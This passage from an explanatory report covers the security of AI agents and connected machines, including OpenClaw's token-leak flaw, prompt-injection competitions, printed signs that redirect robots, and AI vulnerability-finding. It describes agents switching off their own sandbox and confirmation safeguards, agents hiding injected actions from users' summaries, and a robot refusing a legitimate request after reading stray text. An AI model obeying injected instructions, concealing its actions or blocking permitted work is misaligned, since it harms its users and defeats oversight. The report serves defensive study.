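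The ability to edit posts mattered more than it would on a forum for people, because some of the readers were agents with access to their owners' email and files. An intruder could have added instructions for these agents to a popular post. Wiz raised this possibility but didn't test it.

A researcher at the security company Tenable (2026) tried something similar by posting on Moltbook as an ordinary participant. He asked agents for information about their computers and tried to get them to run a command, with "minimal success", though he got some information. This is weak evidence that the agents were safe, because he made only a few attempts and couldn't tell which accounts belonged to real agents. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2026) that the agents' conversations with each other were mostly performative, but that Moltbook was a live demonstration of what security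 researchers had warned about.

### One link to control an OpenClaw assistant

Many of the agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people install on their own computers. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, created it. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* dates the assistant's public launch to November 2025. OpenClaw was first called Clawdbot, then briefly Moltbot. Users can connect it to their email, calendar, messaging apps and smart-home devices, and let it run commands on the computer.

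The user manages the assistant from a control page in a web browser. The page connects to OpenClaw's gateway, which passes the user's orders to the agent. To show that the user is allowed to give orders, the page sends the gateway a token. According to OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), the public advisory for CVE-2026-25253, a link could specify a different gateway, and the page would connect to it and send it the token without asking the user. A user who clicked on a malicious link therefore gave the attacker the token.

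*1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (depthfirst, 2026) reported that a malicious page could reach OpenClaw's gateway through the user's own browser, even when OpenClaw wasn't exposed to the internet, because the gateway didn't check which website a connection came from.

OpenClaw had two safeguards against a misbehaving agent. It asked the user before running dangerous commands, and users could confine commands to a sandbox, an area isolated from the rest of the computer. But the stolen token also gave access to the settings for both safeguards, so an intruder could switch them off and then run any command on the computer. Yarbo's emergency stop had the same flaw, since an intruder could cancel it over the same connection used to drive the mower.

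The fixed version, 2026.1.29, prompts the user to confirm a new gateway before connecting. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) gives the release date as 30 January, one day later than the version number suggests. The security company that reported the flaw, depthfirst, published its full account on 1 February, so users had two or three days to update before anyone could read how the attack worked.

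No public record shows that criminals used the flaw in those first days. An entry CISA added to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) on 3 February lists only a proof of concept. But criminals were already targeting OpenClaw users by a simpler method. Fortune cited a report that found 14 fake add-ons, uploaded within days to the site where users get new functions for their assistants. The add-ons were disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected the computers of people who installed them.

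### Counting the exposed installations

Censys, a company that scans the internet, found that the number of publicly reachable OpenClaw installations rose from about 1,000 to 21,639 in less than a week, ending on 31 January. Most still required a token to use. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* soon counted 40,214 and flagged about 15,200 of them as apparently open to takeover. By 12 February the count had passed 135,000, according to *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026).

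These are counts of installations that responded to a scan, not of agents that anyone took over. SecurityScorecard, which sells security services, also linked 53,300 exposed installations to earlier data breaches, which is more than the total it said it had found. The figures came from a dashboard that updates every 15 minutes, so the company may have mixed numbers from different times. Its evidence that most installations were out of date is indirect but reasonable, since 78% of the control panels it could read still displayed one of the software's old names.

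The companies also disagree about why so many installations were exposed. SecurityScorecard says that OpenClaw accepted connections from the whole internet unless the owner changed a setting. Censys says that it accepted connections only from the same computer by default, and that some owners had chosen to allow outside connections. depthfirst also describes most installations as local. If SecurityScorecard is right, the developers could have protected thousands of inexperienced users by changing one default, as Unitronics could have by dropping its shared password. If Censys is right, the owners had accepted some exposure in return for remote access, as many waterworks had.

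Neither explanation matters much for the January flaw. The attack went through the user's browser, so it also worked on installations that no scan could detect. The number of people at risk was therefore probably larger than any of the early counts.

The number of exposed OpenClaw installations also grew after the warnings. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* notes that the first scan for a vulnerability usually finds the most exposed installations, and that the number then falls as owners install the fix. With OpenClaw, new users were arriving faster than existing users were securing their installations.

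### Prompt injection and the stolen password

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material an AI system reads, so that the system follows them as if its user had given them. The material might be an email, a web page, a comment in a computer program or a printed sign.

Suppose Marta asks her AI assistant to read the newsletters of three bakeries and order a birthday cake from the cheapest. One bakery has added a line to its newsletter telling any AI assistant to order from that bakery, whatever the price. The assistant follows this instruction and buys the most expensive cake. It uses Marta's own account and card, and its software is still what she installed. The bakery's records show an ordinary order from a genuine customer. Changing all her passwords would not prevent the same thing from happening again.

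Better authentication could stop a thief who used Marta's password to pose as her or her assistant. In the cake example, however, the real assistant placed the order with Marta's permission to buy a cake, so none of the checks missing at Moltbook would have stopped it.

The weakness arises because the model receives Marta's request and the newsletters as one long sequence of words, and it has no dependable way to distinguish orders from information. Developers can label the newsletters as untrusted and train the model to ignore instructions in them. This makes the model less likely to follow those instructions, but unlike a signature check, it isn't a fixed rule. The computers on a CAN bus have a related problem because they can't identify the sender of a message.

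### An assistant that could rewrite its own settings

A documented case in OpenClaw also shows what prompt injection could do to a deployed assistant. OpenClaw's agent could change some of the software's settings for the user. This is convenient but risky, because the settings include the agent's own restrictions. A guard was supposed to stop the agent from changing those restrictions.

GitLab's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026), published on 25 April, reports that the guard didn't cover several protected settings, including those for the sandbox, add-ons and the gateway's authentication. If the model had access to a tool meant only for the owner, an outsider could have used a single successful injection of malicious instructions to make it change these settings, leaving the assistant permanently less secure.

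A second advisory followed ten days later. According to GitLab's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), the guard used a list of forbidden settings that the developers maintained by hand, and the list became incomplete as they added settings to OpenClaw. A list of permitted settings would have been safer because the guard would have blocked any setting the developers forgot to list. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) rates the second flaw as high severity and lists 2026.4.23 as the fixed version. OpenClaw numbers its releases by date, so users could presumably install the fix almost two weeks before the advisory appeared.

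Neither advisory describes a real attack. The fixes limit what the model can change if it follows instructions it finds in an email or web page, but they don't stop it from following them.

### How often prompt injection works

The best measurements come from competitions in which people try to make agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Attacks hidden in outside material had a reported success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for instructions that the attacker gave the agent directly. These can't be percentages of all attempts, because only about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. But the gap suggests that developers had done much more to protect agents against hostile users than against hostile documents.

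Repeating an attack made it much more likely to succeed. When the organisers tested a selection of the attacks, ten tries were enough to break most models nearly every time.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, counting an attack only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user a final reply that didn't reveal it. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the injected text makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal answer and misses the deadline.

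The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attackers succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper, which is a reason to be careful with the ranking, but the participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

These rates are probably higher than an ordinary criminal would achieve per attempt, because participants could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. An outsider would usually have to guess both. But an attacker can send a malicious email thousands of times at almost no cost, and even at a 0.5% success rate, one in 200 attempts as good as these would work on average. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards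 the results.

Models' capability, as measured by a science test, correlated only weakly with their resistance to attack, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more. Newer models may still be getting safer. When the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that drop could come from how the attacks were selected, since some were included because they had worked on the older model.

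The models also shared weaknesses. The 44 attacks in the collection that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker therefore doesn't always need to know which model an assistant uses.

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training alone won't be enough. They recommend designs that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text away from the part that decides on actions. For example, Marta's assistant might read the newsletters with one model that can only fill in a table of prices, and order the cake with another that never sees the newsletters. The bakery could still lie about its price, but it couldn't give the assistant instructions. The competition didn't test such designs. They also make assistants less useful,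 because people want them to act on what they read, for example by accepting an invitation or following the directions in a colleague's email.

### Robots that read signs

A language model that plans a robot's movements can make the same mistake, with physical consequences. Two projects from 2024, RoboPAIR and BadRobot, showed that people could prompt such robots to perform harmful actions. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes RoboPAIR as an automated search for wording that works, and BadRobot as a set of malicious requests for physical actions. In both, the attacker addressed the robot as its user would.

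Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, later put the words on signs in the robot's surroundings instead, misleading models that controlled a simulated drone, a simulated car and a real robotic vehicle. They found that a sign's appearance mattered as well as its wording. In one driving scene, the word "Proceed" had no effect until the researchers slightly changed the sign's colours. The model then drove on when it should have stopped.

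In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler attack. They photographed a table with baskets, plastic fruit and vegetables, and a printed note, then asked three models to plan how a robot arm should sort the items. Some of the 20 notes were made to look like labels, and others like new rules or official instructions.

| Study | System | Attacks that worked |
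|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues | Object tracking from the air, simulated | Up to 95.5% |
| Burbano and colleagues | Driving, simulated | Up to 81.8% |
| Burbano and colleagues | Drone landing, simulated | Up to 72.8% |
| Burbano and colleagues | Real robotic vehicle | At least 87% |
| Samarakoon and colleagues | Sorting plans by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.4% |
| Samarakoon and colleagues | Sorting plans by GPT-4o | 27.0% |
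| Samarakoon and colleagues | Sorting plans by Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.0% |

The higher rates are probably due largely to preparation. Burbano and colleagues used software to search for the most effective wording, colour, size and position, and assumed that the attacker knew the instructions the developers had given the model. Samarakoon and colleagues put fixed notes in a fixed place. Their result better indicates what somebody with a printer could do on a first try, though it comes from older models and still photographs, without a moving robot.

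In 99.9% of the successful sorting attacks, the model's written explanation mentioned the note. The models had therefore read the note correctly and treated it as an order, unlike a car that misreads the scene and brakes for a projected pedestrian. A more detailed command from the operator didn't help. Attacks on Gemini worked 41.2% of the time when the command spelled out the whole sorting rule, and about half as often when it only named a basket.

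Samarakoon and colleagues also tested three defences. Warning the model to ignore text in the scene was 75% to 100% effective, depending on the model, and checking the plan a second time was 85% to 100% effective. Covering all the text in the image before passing it to the model stopped every attack, but it would also prevent a robot from reading text it needs, such as the label on a medicine bottle.

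A robot controlled by an AI model can also ignore a genuine warning. In an experiment in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a user asked a robot arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, with a handwritten note nearby saying that the paint was wet. The GPT-4o model controlling the arm ignored the note and moved the toy. In another trial, it refused a legitimate request because a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around". The researchers' filter handled both cases correctly, but two staged cases don't show how well it would work in a real workshop. A robot that obeyed every safety notice would also be easy to disable, because anyone could stop it with false but plausible warnings, a type of attack that *AuthGuard-R* describes.

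Most of these attacks require someone to put a sign where the robot will see it, so they aren't remote takeovers. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) considers a remote version, in which an attacker inserts the words by breaking into the system that assigns the robot's tasks. This would combine an ordinary intrusion with prompt injection.

### How far the comparison with cars and controllers holds

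SecurityScorecard argues that AI agents do "not create new classes of vulnerability" but inherit old ones and amplify their effects. This describes Moltbook and the January flaw in OpenClaw well. At Moltbook, a missing access rule exposed the agents' accounts, much as missing checks had exposed Kias and vacuum cleaners. OpenClaw's control page sent its token to a stranger, a flaw that a car app could also have had.

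It is less convincing for prompt injection. Unitree's robots had a seemingly similar problem, since an attacker could hide a command in the text of their Wi-Fi settings. But a programmer can fix that fault completely by making the robot never treat a network's name as a command. Nobody can fix an assistant this way, because its job is to understand what it reads and act on it.

Repairing AI agents is only partly like repairing cars. Moltbook's maintainer protected every account centrally, as Subaru had protected every car. A company that runs its own agents could also protect them centrally, and could replace the model they all use at once. OpenClaw runs on its users' computers, so each user has to install the new version, like a Jeep owner updating a car from a USB drive. Installing it is much quicker than visiting a dealer, but SecurityScorecard's scan suggests that many users hadn't done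 it.

Unlike a Yarbo mower's owner, an AI agent's owner can revoke its credentials, though this may take a lot of work. An intruder who takes over an agent inherits whatever access it already has, as SecurityScorecard points out, and that can include email, cloud services and a company's internal systems. The owner then has to remember every service the agent could use and cancel its access to each one. Cancelling access may not stop a task that has already begun. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an outside audit of OpenClaw found 24 flaws, none of them critical and all since repaired, and its developers concluded that software has to recheck permissions during a long task, not just at the start.

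The breadth of that access also makes it hard to say how much control an intruder has gained. Someone who takes over a Subaru account can unlock and start a car, but someone who takes over an assistant can do whatever its owner has allowed, which might be reading a calendar or might include sending money and opening the garage. The valves of the dam at Bremanger physically limited how much water could be released, while an agent is limited by the permissions its owner sets. The flaws in OpenClaw show that an intruder may be able to change the permissions that the agent's own software enforces.

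Limits are safer when they are enforced outside the agent. If Marta's bank refuses any payment over £30 from the card she gave her assistant, instructions in a newsletter can't raise that limit, just as an intruder on a refinery's network can't reprogram a spring-loaded relief valve.

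## AI systems that find weaknesses in deployed machines

AI agents can also search other machines for weaknesses. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) used one to examine a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton that helps people walk, and a window-cleaning robot. They reported 38 flaws after about seven hours of testing.

Most of the demonstrations described so far began with someone who was able to examine a product and willing to spend weeks on it. Few people have that skill, and even fewer would use it on an obscure product such as a window-cleaning robot. If software can do much of the work, manufacturers of obscure products can no longer assume that nobody will look for weaknesses in them.

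### Three robots in seven hours

CAI is an open-source tool that uses language models to run security tests. The researchers gave it each robot's product name but no technical documents. It looked for ways to connect to the robot, tested them for weaknesses and, where feasible, built a working attack. A person guided each test and stepped in for safety reasons when the tool moved on to the manufacturer's servers.

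The researchers counted nine flaws in the Hookii mower, 12 in the Hypershell exoskeleton and 17 in the HOBOT window cleaner. All three products had basic authentication failures, and those in the mower exposed at least 267 connected machines.

The evidence is weaker for some flaws than for others. For two of the exoskeleton's flaws, it comes only from reading the app's code, and one flaw in the window cleaner's cloud platform appeared only once. The researchers also suspected a fault that might disrupt the exoskeleton's motors but didn't confirm it with a working attack. They assigned the severity scores themselves and rated 30 of the 38 flaws critical or high.

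The paper overstates the time saved. According to its summary, such flaws would previously have taken months of specialised research to find, but its own estimate for human experts is 33 hours. Neither that figure nor the seven hours was measured in a controlled test. In the only human comparison, an outside team examined the exoskeleton and got similar results in about five hours.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also claim that anyone with a tool like CAI can now do this work. They didn't test that, because Alias Robotics, the company that develops CAI, ran the assessments. Alias Robotics sells security for robots, and the paper calls for AI-based defences that would build on its product. A better test would have people with no security training use CAI on robots that someone else chose.

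The DJI Romo case gives the claim some support, because an AI coding assistant helped an owner who wasn't even looking for flaws.

### Simulated attacks on an office and a plant

The robots were small products with simple faults. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured whether these models can carry out a long attack across a network. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. Taking over the company network in "The Last Ones" requires 32 steps, and the attack on an industrial control system in "Cooling Tower" requires seven.

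According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), no model had ever completed "The Last Ones" before Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI soon tested a newer version of the same model and published the results in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 runs | Not completed |
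| GPT-5.5, from OpenAI | 2 of 10 runs, later reported as 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |

With ten runs each, the difference between three and six could easily be due to chance. The result on "Cooling Tower" is firmer, since a single success shows that a model can finish it.

The earlier failures on that range offered limited reassurance, because both models had got stuck on the office network before reaching the control system, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI had cautioned that the result did not necessarily show Mythos Preview was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

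These ranges are easier than most real targets. The networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. According to The Decoder, there was also no security monitoring, and the model faced no consequences for actions that would normally raise an alarm. The intruders at Petro Rabigh had to stay hidden for almost a year, which is much harder than attacking an unmonitored network.

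But some real sites are similar to an undefended network. An attack that works only on such a network would probably have worked at the unstaffed Polish substations. It would have been less likely to work at the large Polish heat plant, which had effective security software.

A model that finishes "Cooling Tower" may still be unable to cause an explosion at a refinery, because a simulated plant with seven steps can test only a little of the process knowledge that Dragos thought such an attack would need.

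AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by the time human experts need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than that trend predicted. AISI could not say whether the two models marked the start of a faster trend, partly because its test had too few hard tasks. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more.

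AISI said it was developing tougher cyber ranges with active defences. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that AI agents had broken into real organisations' systems during evaluations.

### Flaws that don't crash anything

Engineers have long used software to look for flaws automatically. A common method, fuzzing, runs a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs and checks whether it crashes. Fuzzing can find memory faults like the one in the Nissan Leaf's Bluetooth software, but it would probably have missed the fault in Kia's dealer portal. The portal's programmers had left out a rule to stop dealers from taking control of cars they had never sold, so the portal allowed it without crashing.

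Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs and concluded that the simplest methods worked best.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes the test, for which researchers chose 21 known bugs in database, image and file-compression software, all disclosed between 2016 and 2026. They gave the model the old source code but not the repair. The model had to produce an input that made the old and repaired versions behave differently, so it got no credit for vaguely suspecting some part of the code.

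Without hints, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs by reviewing the code, while fuzzing with a model's help found none. When the researchers told Claude Mythos 5 which rule the program was supposed to follow, it found 20, so working out the rule seems to be the hard part.

Newer models did better, though memory may account for part of the improvement. Without hints, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug and Mythos 5.2 found 15. But when the researchers asked about the bugs without showing any code, the newest models recalled at least eight of the ten disclosed up to 2024. Of the nine bugs unfamiliar to every model, Mythos 5.2 found five, Claude Opus 4.5 found one, and Sonnet 4.5 found none. The sample is small, but it suggests a real improvement.

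Anthropic ran this test on its own models, and none of the 21 bugs was in a car, a robot or an industrial controller. Extending the result from an image library to a dealer portal is a reasonable inference, because the faults in both break a rule without causing a crash.

If it holds, manufacturers may have the advantage. The models in Anthropic's test could read the source code. Kia can show a model the code of its dealer portal, while an outsider normally sees only the pages the server sends. Kia also knows its own rules, such as that dealers may command only the cars they sold, and the jump from 11 bugs to 20 shows how much stating such rules helps. The advantage is smaller for software inside a machine, because an attacker can buy the machine and extract a copy of the software.

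The same project also found new bugs. One, in an open-source security chip design called Caliptra, could have let the chip run unverified firmware. Caliptra's developers had fixed it by the time Anthropic published. In machines that depend on signed software, as the Leaf's second chip does, a similar logic bug in the signature check could let an attacker install altered code.

### The case that repair is falling behind

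Finding a flaw does not protect users until someone fixes it. By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports and completed 97 fixes.

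That is about 6% of the reports. The final share will be higher, because many of the reports were probably recent and maintainers have had months to work on them since. Anthropic says there are too few people to check the findings, which explains the delay. Some projects asked the company to stop sending reports until they had dealt with the ones they already had, according to etn.se's *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos*.

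The raw count also exaggerates the danger. The model rated eight of the published flaws with CVE numbers as critical, but only one kept that rating after independent scoring and review by the maintainers. In one case the model had not taken into account that an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Overstated ratings direct scarce reviewers to the wrong flaws.

A security fix has to go through more steps to reach a machine than to reach ordinary software. When maintainers fix a flaw in Linux, which runs on Yarbo's mowers and many other devices, the manufacturer still has to notice the fix, add it to its own software, test it on the machine and get it to every owner. Some manufacturers never start this process. Hypershell, for example, told Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues that it was not "pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports". Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that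 only about half the robot flaws in the Robotic Hacking Community's database have a confirmed fix.

A published fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new software to see what changed. Anthropic's research team writes that a large fraction of real-world harm comes from flaws that have been disclosed but patched on only some devices. In the team's tests, Mythos Preview turned a known flaw in the Linux kernel into an attack that gave full control of a computer. Help Net Security reported that this took less than a day and cost under $2,000 in computing. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite other work in which AI systems reproduced attacks for published vulnerabilities at an average of $2.77 each. The costs presumably differ so much because the tasks differed in difficulty.

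These laboratory figures measure how quickly a model can build an attack. A criminal with similar tools would need at least that long before using one.

The faster attackers work out an attack, the longer unpatched robots are exposed to it. Suppose a robot maker publishes a fix today, owners install it after 90 days, and attackers need 30 days to work out an attack. The robots are exposed for 60 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, the exposure grows to 89 days. The attackers' speed matters much less when a fix reaches every machine within hours, as Subaru's did.

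### The reply that makers can search first

Manufacturers can run the same tools on machines they haven't sold yet. A flaw they fix before sale needs no later update, and attackers have no published fix to study.

Google already uses AI to look for vulnerabilities in V8, the part of its Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, reports that over six months an AI system found 45 vulnerabilities there and a fuzzer found 37. He recommends that vendors use both, so that as many flaws as possible are reported before they affect users.

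The file transfer program curl may show what finding and fixing bugs with AI tools achieves. Its developers had used several such tools for eight to ten months and removed two or three hundred bugs before Mythos, a stronger model, examined the code. Mythos reported five vulnerabilities, and the project accepted one, of low severity. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, concluded that the hype about Mythos was mainly marketing, though he considers AI tools in general far better than the older kind. It is also possible, as etn.se notes, that little remained to find, and both explanations could be true.

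AI can also help prove that software lacks certain kinds of flaws. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes using Claude to write mathematical proofs that the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries has certain security properties. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs somebody tried, a proof covers every possible input. But it guarantees only the property it states, so a door controller proven never to misuse its memory could still accept commands from the wrong person.

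For machines that rarely get updates, removing unnecessary code may be even more useful. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports on a project in which Claude looked for code that outsiders could reach but had no need to. Anthropic argues that closing off such code reduces the risk from all its unknown flaws at once. For example, if the Jeep's message service had never accepted connections from the mobile network, the car's other faults would have been far harder to reach from another city.

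*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies early access to the model so that they could get a head start on securing their own software. By 22 May, about 50 companies had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, according to etn.se. But within a month of the launch, Axios reported that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at finding vulnerabilities and that the defenders' lead was disappearing faster than expected.

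Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased model built against widely used browsers and operating systems. According to Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux*, Anthropic reported the flaws to the software makers before publishing, and fixes were available by then. Root.cz also notes that nobody has independently repeated the tests.

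The companies behind those products have large security teams and can send updates directly to users. A small robot maker may have neither, and AI tools will not give it a reason to care about security. Yarbo could have discovered without a language model that all its robots had the same root password. Testing before release also comes too late for the controllers, cars and robots already in use.

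### Measurements that could settle it

The most useful comparison would be between how long attackers take to first use a flaw after its disclosure and how long it takes for most machines of the same product to get the fix. The laboratory results suggest that the first period could shrink to about a day. To show that it has, investigators would need dated records of attacks on real machines, but the logs may be lost in an attack, as they were in Poland.

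The value of searching before release also depends on how many of the same flaws makers and attackers find, because attackers can still exploit any that the maker misses. In Groß's comparison of an AI system with a fuzzer, only 25% of the reported bugs overlapped, although separate experiments put the likely overlap at about 60%. Two AI models from different companies might find more of the same bugs, which a trial on the same robot's software could test.

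A third test would have one team spend equal time looking for weaknesses in products whose makers used AI review before release and in similar products whose makers didn't. The curl result comes from a single program with unusually careful developers, so it can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the people. A dozen robot mowers from different companies would make a better sample, provided the team didn't know which makers had used AI review.

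## Reporting a vulnerability, from court injunction to legal duty

A flaw found by a person or an AI tool usually stays in the machine until the maker learns of it and repairs it. In 2013 Volkswagen went to the English High Court to stop researchers from publishing a weakness in a car security chip. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers that sell connected products in the European Union have had to report a flaw to the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using it.

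### The steps of coordinated disclosure

VicOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets out the steps of coordinated disclosure for robots and the AI systems that control them, following the international standard ISO/IEC 29147:2018.

Suppose Ines discovers that her robot mower accepts commands from other customers' accounts. She sends the maker a technical description and a proof of concept, which shows that the attack works. She encrypts the email, because anyone who intercepted it could copy the attack. The maker acknowledges the report, so she knows it has reached someone who can act on it. Its engineers verify the flaw by reproducing the attack on their own mower. They write a fix, test it and send it to customers' mowers. The flaw gets a CVE number, and Ines and the maker each publish a description of it on an agreed date.

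VicOne reserves the CVE number before work on the fix begins. *From PHP2Shell To NISG 2026* (2026), by the law firm Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners, explains, however, that getting a number is a separate and generally voluntary step. Authorised organisations assign the numbers, and the manufacturer is often one of them, though its approval isn't always necessary. The researchers who attacked the Nissan Leaf were stuck at this step for more than a year after Nissan confirmed their findings.

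If the maker doesn't answer, Ines can ask a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) to step in. Under an Austrian law in force since 1 October 2026, the national CSIRT can bring the two sides together and coordinate when and how they disclose the flaw. Researchers can report anonymously, which helps anyone who fears a lawsuit. But the CSIRT acts as a mediator, and the maker may ignore it too.

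VicOne doesn't handle flaws in products clearly marked as end-of-life, although people may keep using an old robot for years.

A researcher can also go public without the maker's agreement, as those who found the first Unitree flaws did.

### Publishing or waiting

Many researchers set a deadline when they report a flaw. In *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, Alias Robotics defends a 90-day limit, after which it publishes the details even if the maker has no fix. It publishes sooner if the maker releases a fix before then. The company took the policy from Google and argues that the pressure makes manufacturers repair flaws faster, which gives criminals less time to use them.

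The company also claims that most robot makers ignore security flaws completely. This claim is weak evidence about the industry, because the company sells robot security and gives no figures. But SharkNinja's conduct fits the argument for a deadline, since it fixed its vacuum cleaners' permissions only after the researcher had published.

Publication also helps attackers if users are slow to install the fix. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports on a survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in which 45% of companies that manage IT systems for others took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems.

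Delaying disclosure helps only if the flaw stays secret. Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners cite media reports that information about two recent flaws, together called PHP2Shell, leaked before the security updates were released. Attackers may also have found a flaw independently, in which case the delay mainly keeps victims uninformed.

One compromise is to warn owners early and publish the technical details later. Ines's neighbours can act on a warning to disconnect their mowers without knowing how to take one over. But outsiders can't check a warning without details, so a maker can more easily dismiss it. The remote attack on a car in 2011 had left room for doubt because the car wasn't named.

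### Volkswagen's injunction

The Volkswagen case was about how much detail researchers may publish. Volkswagen used a chip called Megamos Crypto in its immobilisers, which stop a car's engine from starting without the right key. Flavio Garcia, a computer scientist at the University of Birmingham, and his colleagues found weaknesses in the chip and wrote an academic paper. According to York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*, the paper disclosed the secret algorithm the chip uses in its security checks.

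Volkswagen asked the court to stop the researchers from publishing the paper unedited, while the researchers argued that it should appear in full. On 25 June 2013 Mr Justice Birss granted an interim injunction against publication. The IPKat's *Can you Tango with a Megamos?* (2013) called his 46-paragraph judgment unusually short.

An interim injunction keeps things as they are until a trial, so the decision didn't settle whether the researchers had a right to publish. A legal commentary on barnoldlaw (2013) stressed that evidence at a full trial could lead to a different conclusion. It also noted that uninvited testing of commercial security devices is common in the field.

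Courts considering such orders tend to favour delay, because they can allow a paper to appear later but can't make an algorithm secret again. Delay is a sensible way to limit irreversible harm, but it also keeps other researchers from checking the work and drivers from learning how weak their protection against theft may be. An order against publication doesn't by itself require the manufacturer to repair anything, whereas a coordinated disclosure deadline puts pressure on both sides.

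There was a fairly strong case for keeping the details of an immobiliser chip secret. Replacing chips in cars already on the road would presumably be slow and expensive, so thieves could have used published details for years. But the algorithm would have to stay secret for just as long, which counts against relying on secrecy.

### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers still can't be sure they won't be sued or prosecuted. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) acknowledges that they could face criminal and civil liability in some member states. It encourages governments to adopt guidelines against prosecuting security researchers and to exempt them from civil liability, but this passage is in the introductory recitals, which don't bind governments.

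The binding articles give narrower protection. Reporting a flaw to a CSIRT or ENISA doesn't in itself increase a person's liability, but this protection doesn't cover the testing that led to the report. If Ines had steered a stranger's mower to prove her point, the police could still investigate her. Researchers reduce this risk by testing machines they own or have permission to use, as Curry did with a friend's Subaru.

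Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners warn that someone who discloses a flaw prematurely and without authorisation may also be liable for damages if the disclosure was unlawful and caused harm, and the person was at fault.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's Act applies to hardware and software that people are likely to connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or a network. These products include robot mowers, vacuum cleaners and industrial controllers. The Act also covers the maker's servers if the product needs them for one of its functions, such as letting an owner control a smart-home device through the cloud. The missing checks on DJI's and Shark's servers would therefore probably count as flaws in the vacuum cleaners themselves.

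It is less clear whether the Act covers a staff website like Subaru's. The Act doesn't regulate the security of a maker's network as a whole, and it leaves out websites that don't support a product's functions. A robot maker could argue that its support portal is such a website, even if an intruder could use it to command every robot.

Open-source software is largely exempt if its developers don't make money from it. An assistant such as OpenClaw could fall outside the Act for this reason, however many people install it. Organisations that provide long-term support for open-source products intended for commercial use have lighter duties and don't face fines.

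### Cars, buses and the UN regulations

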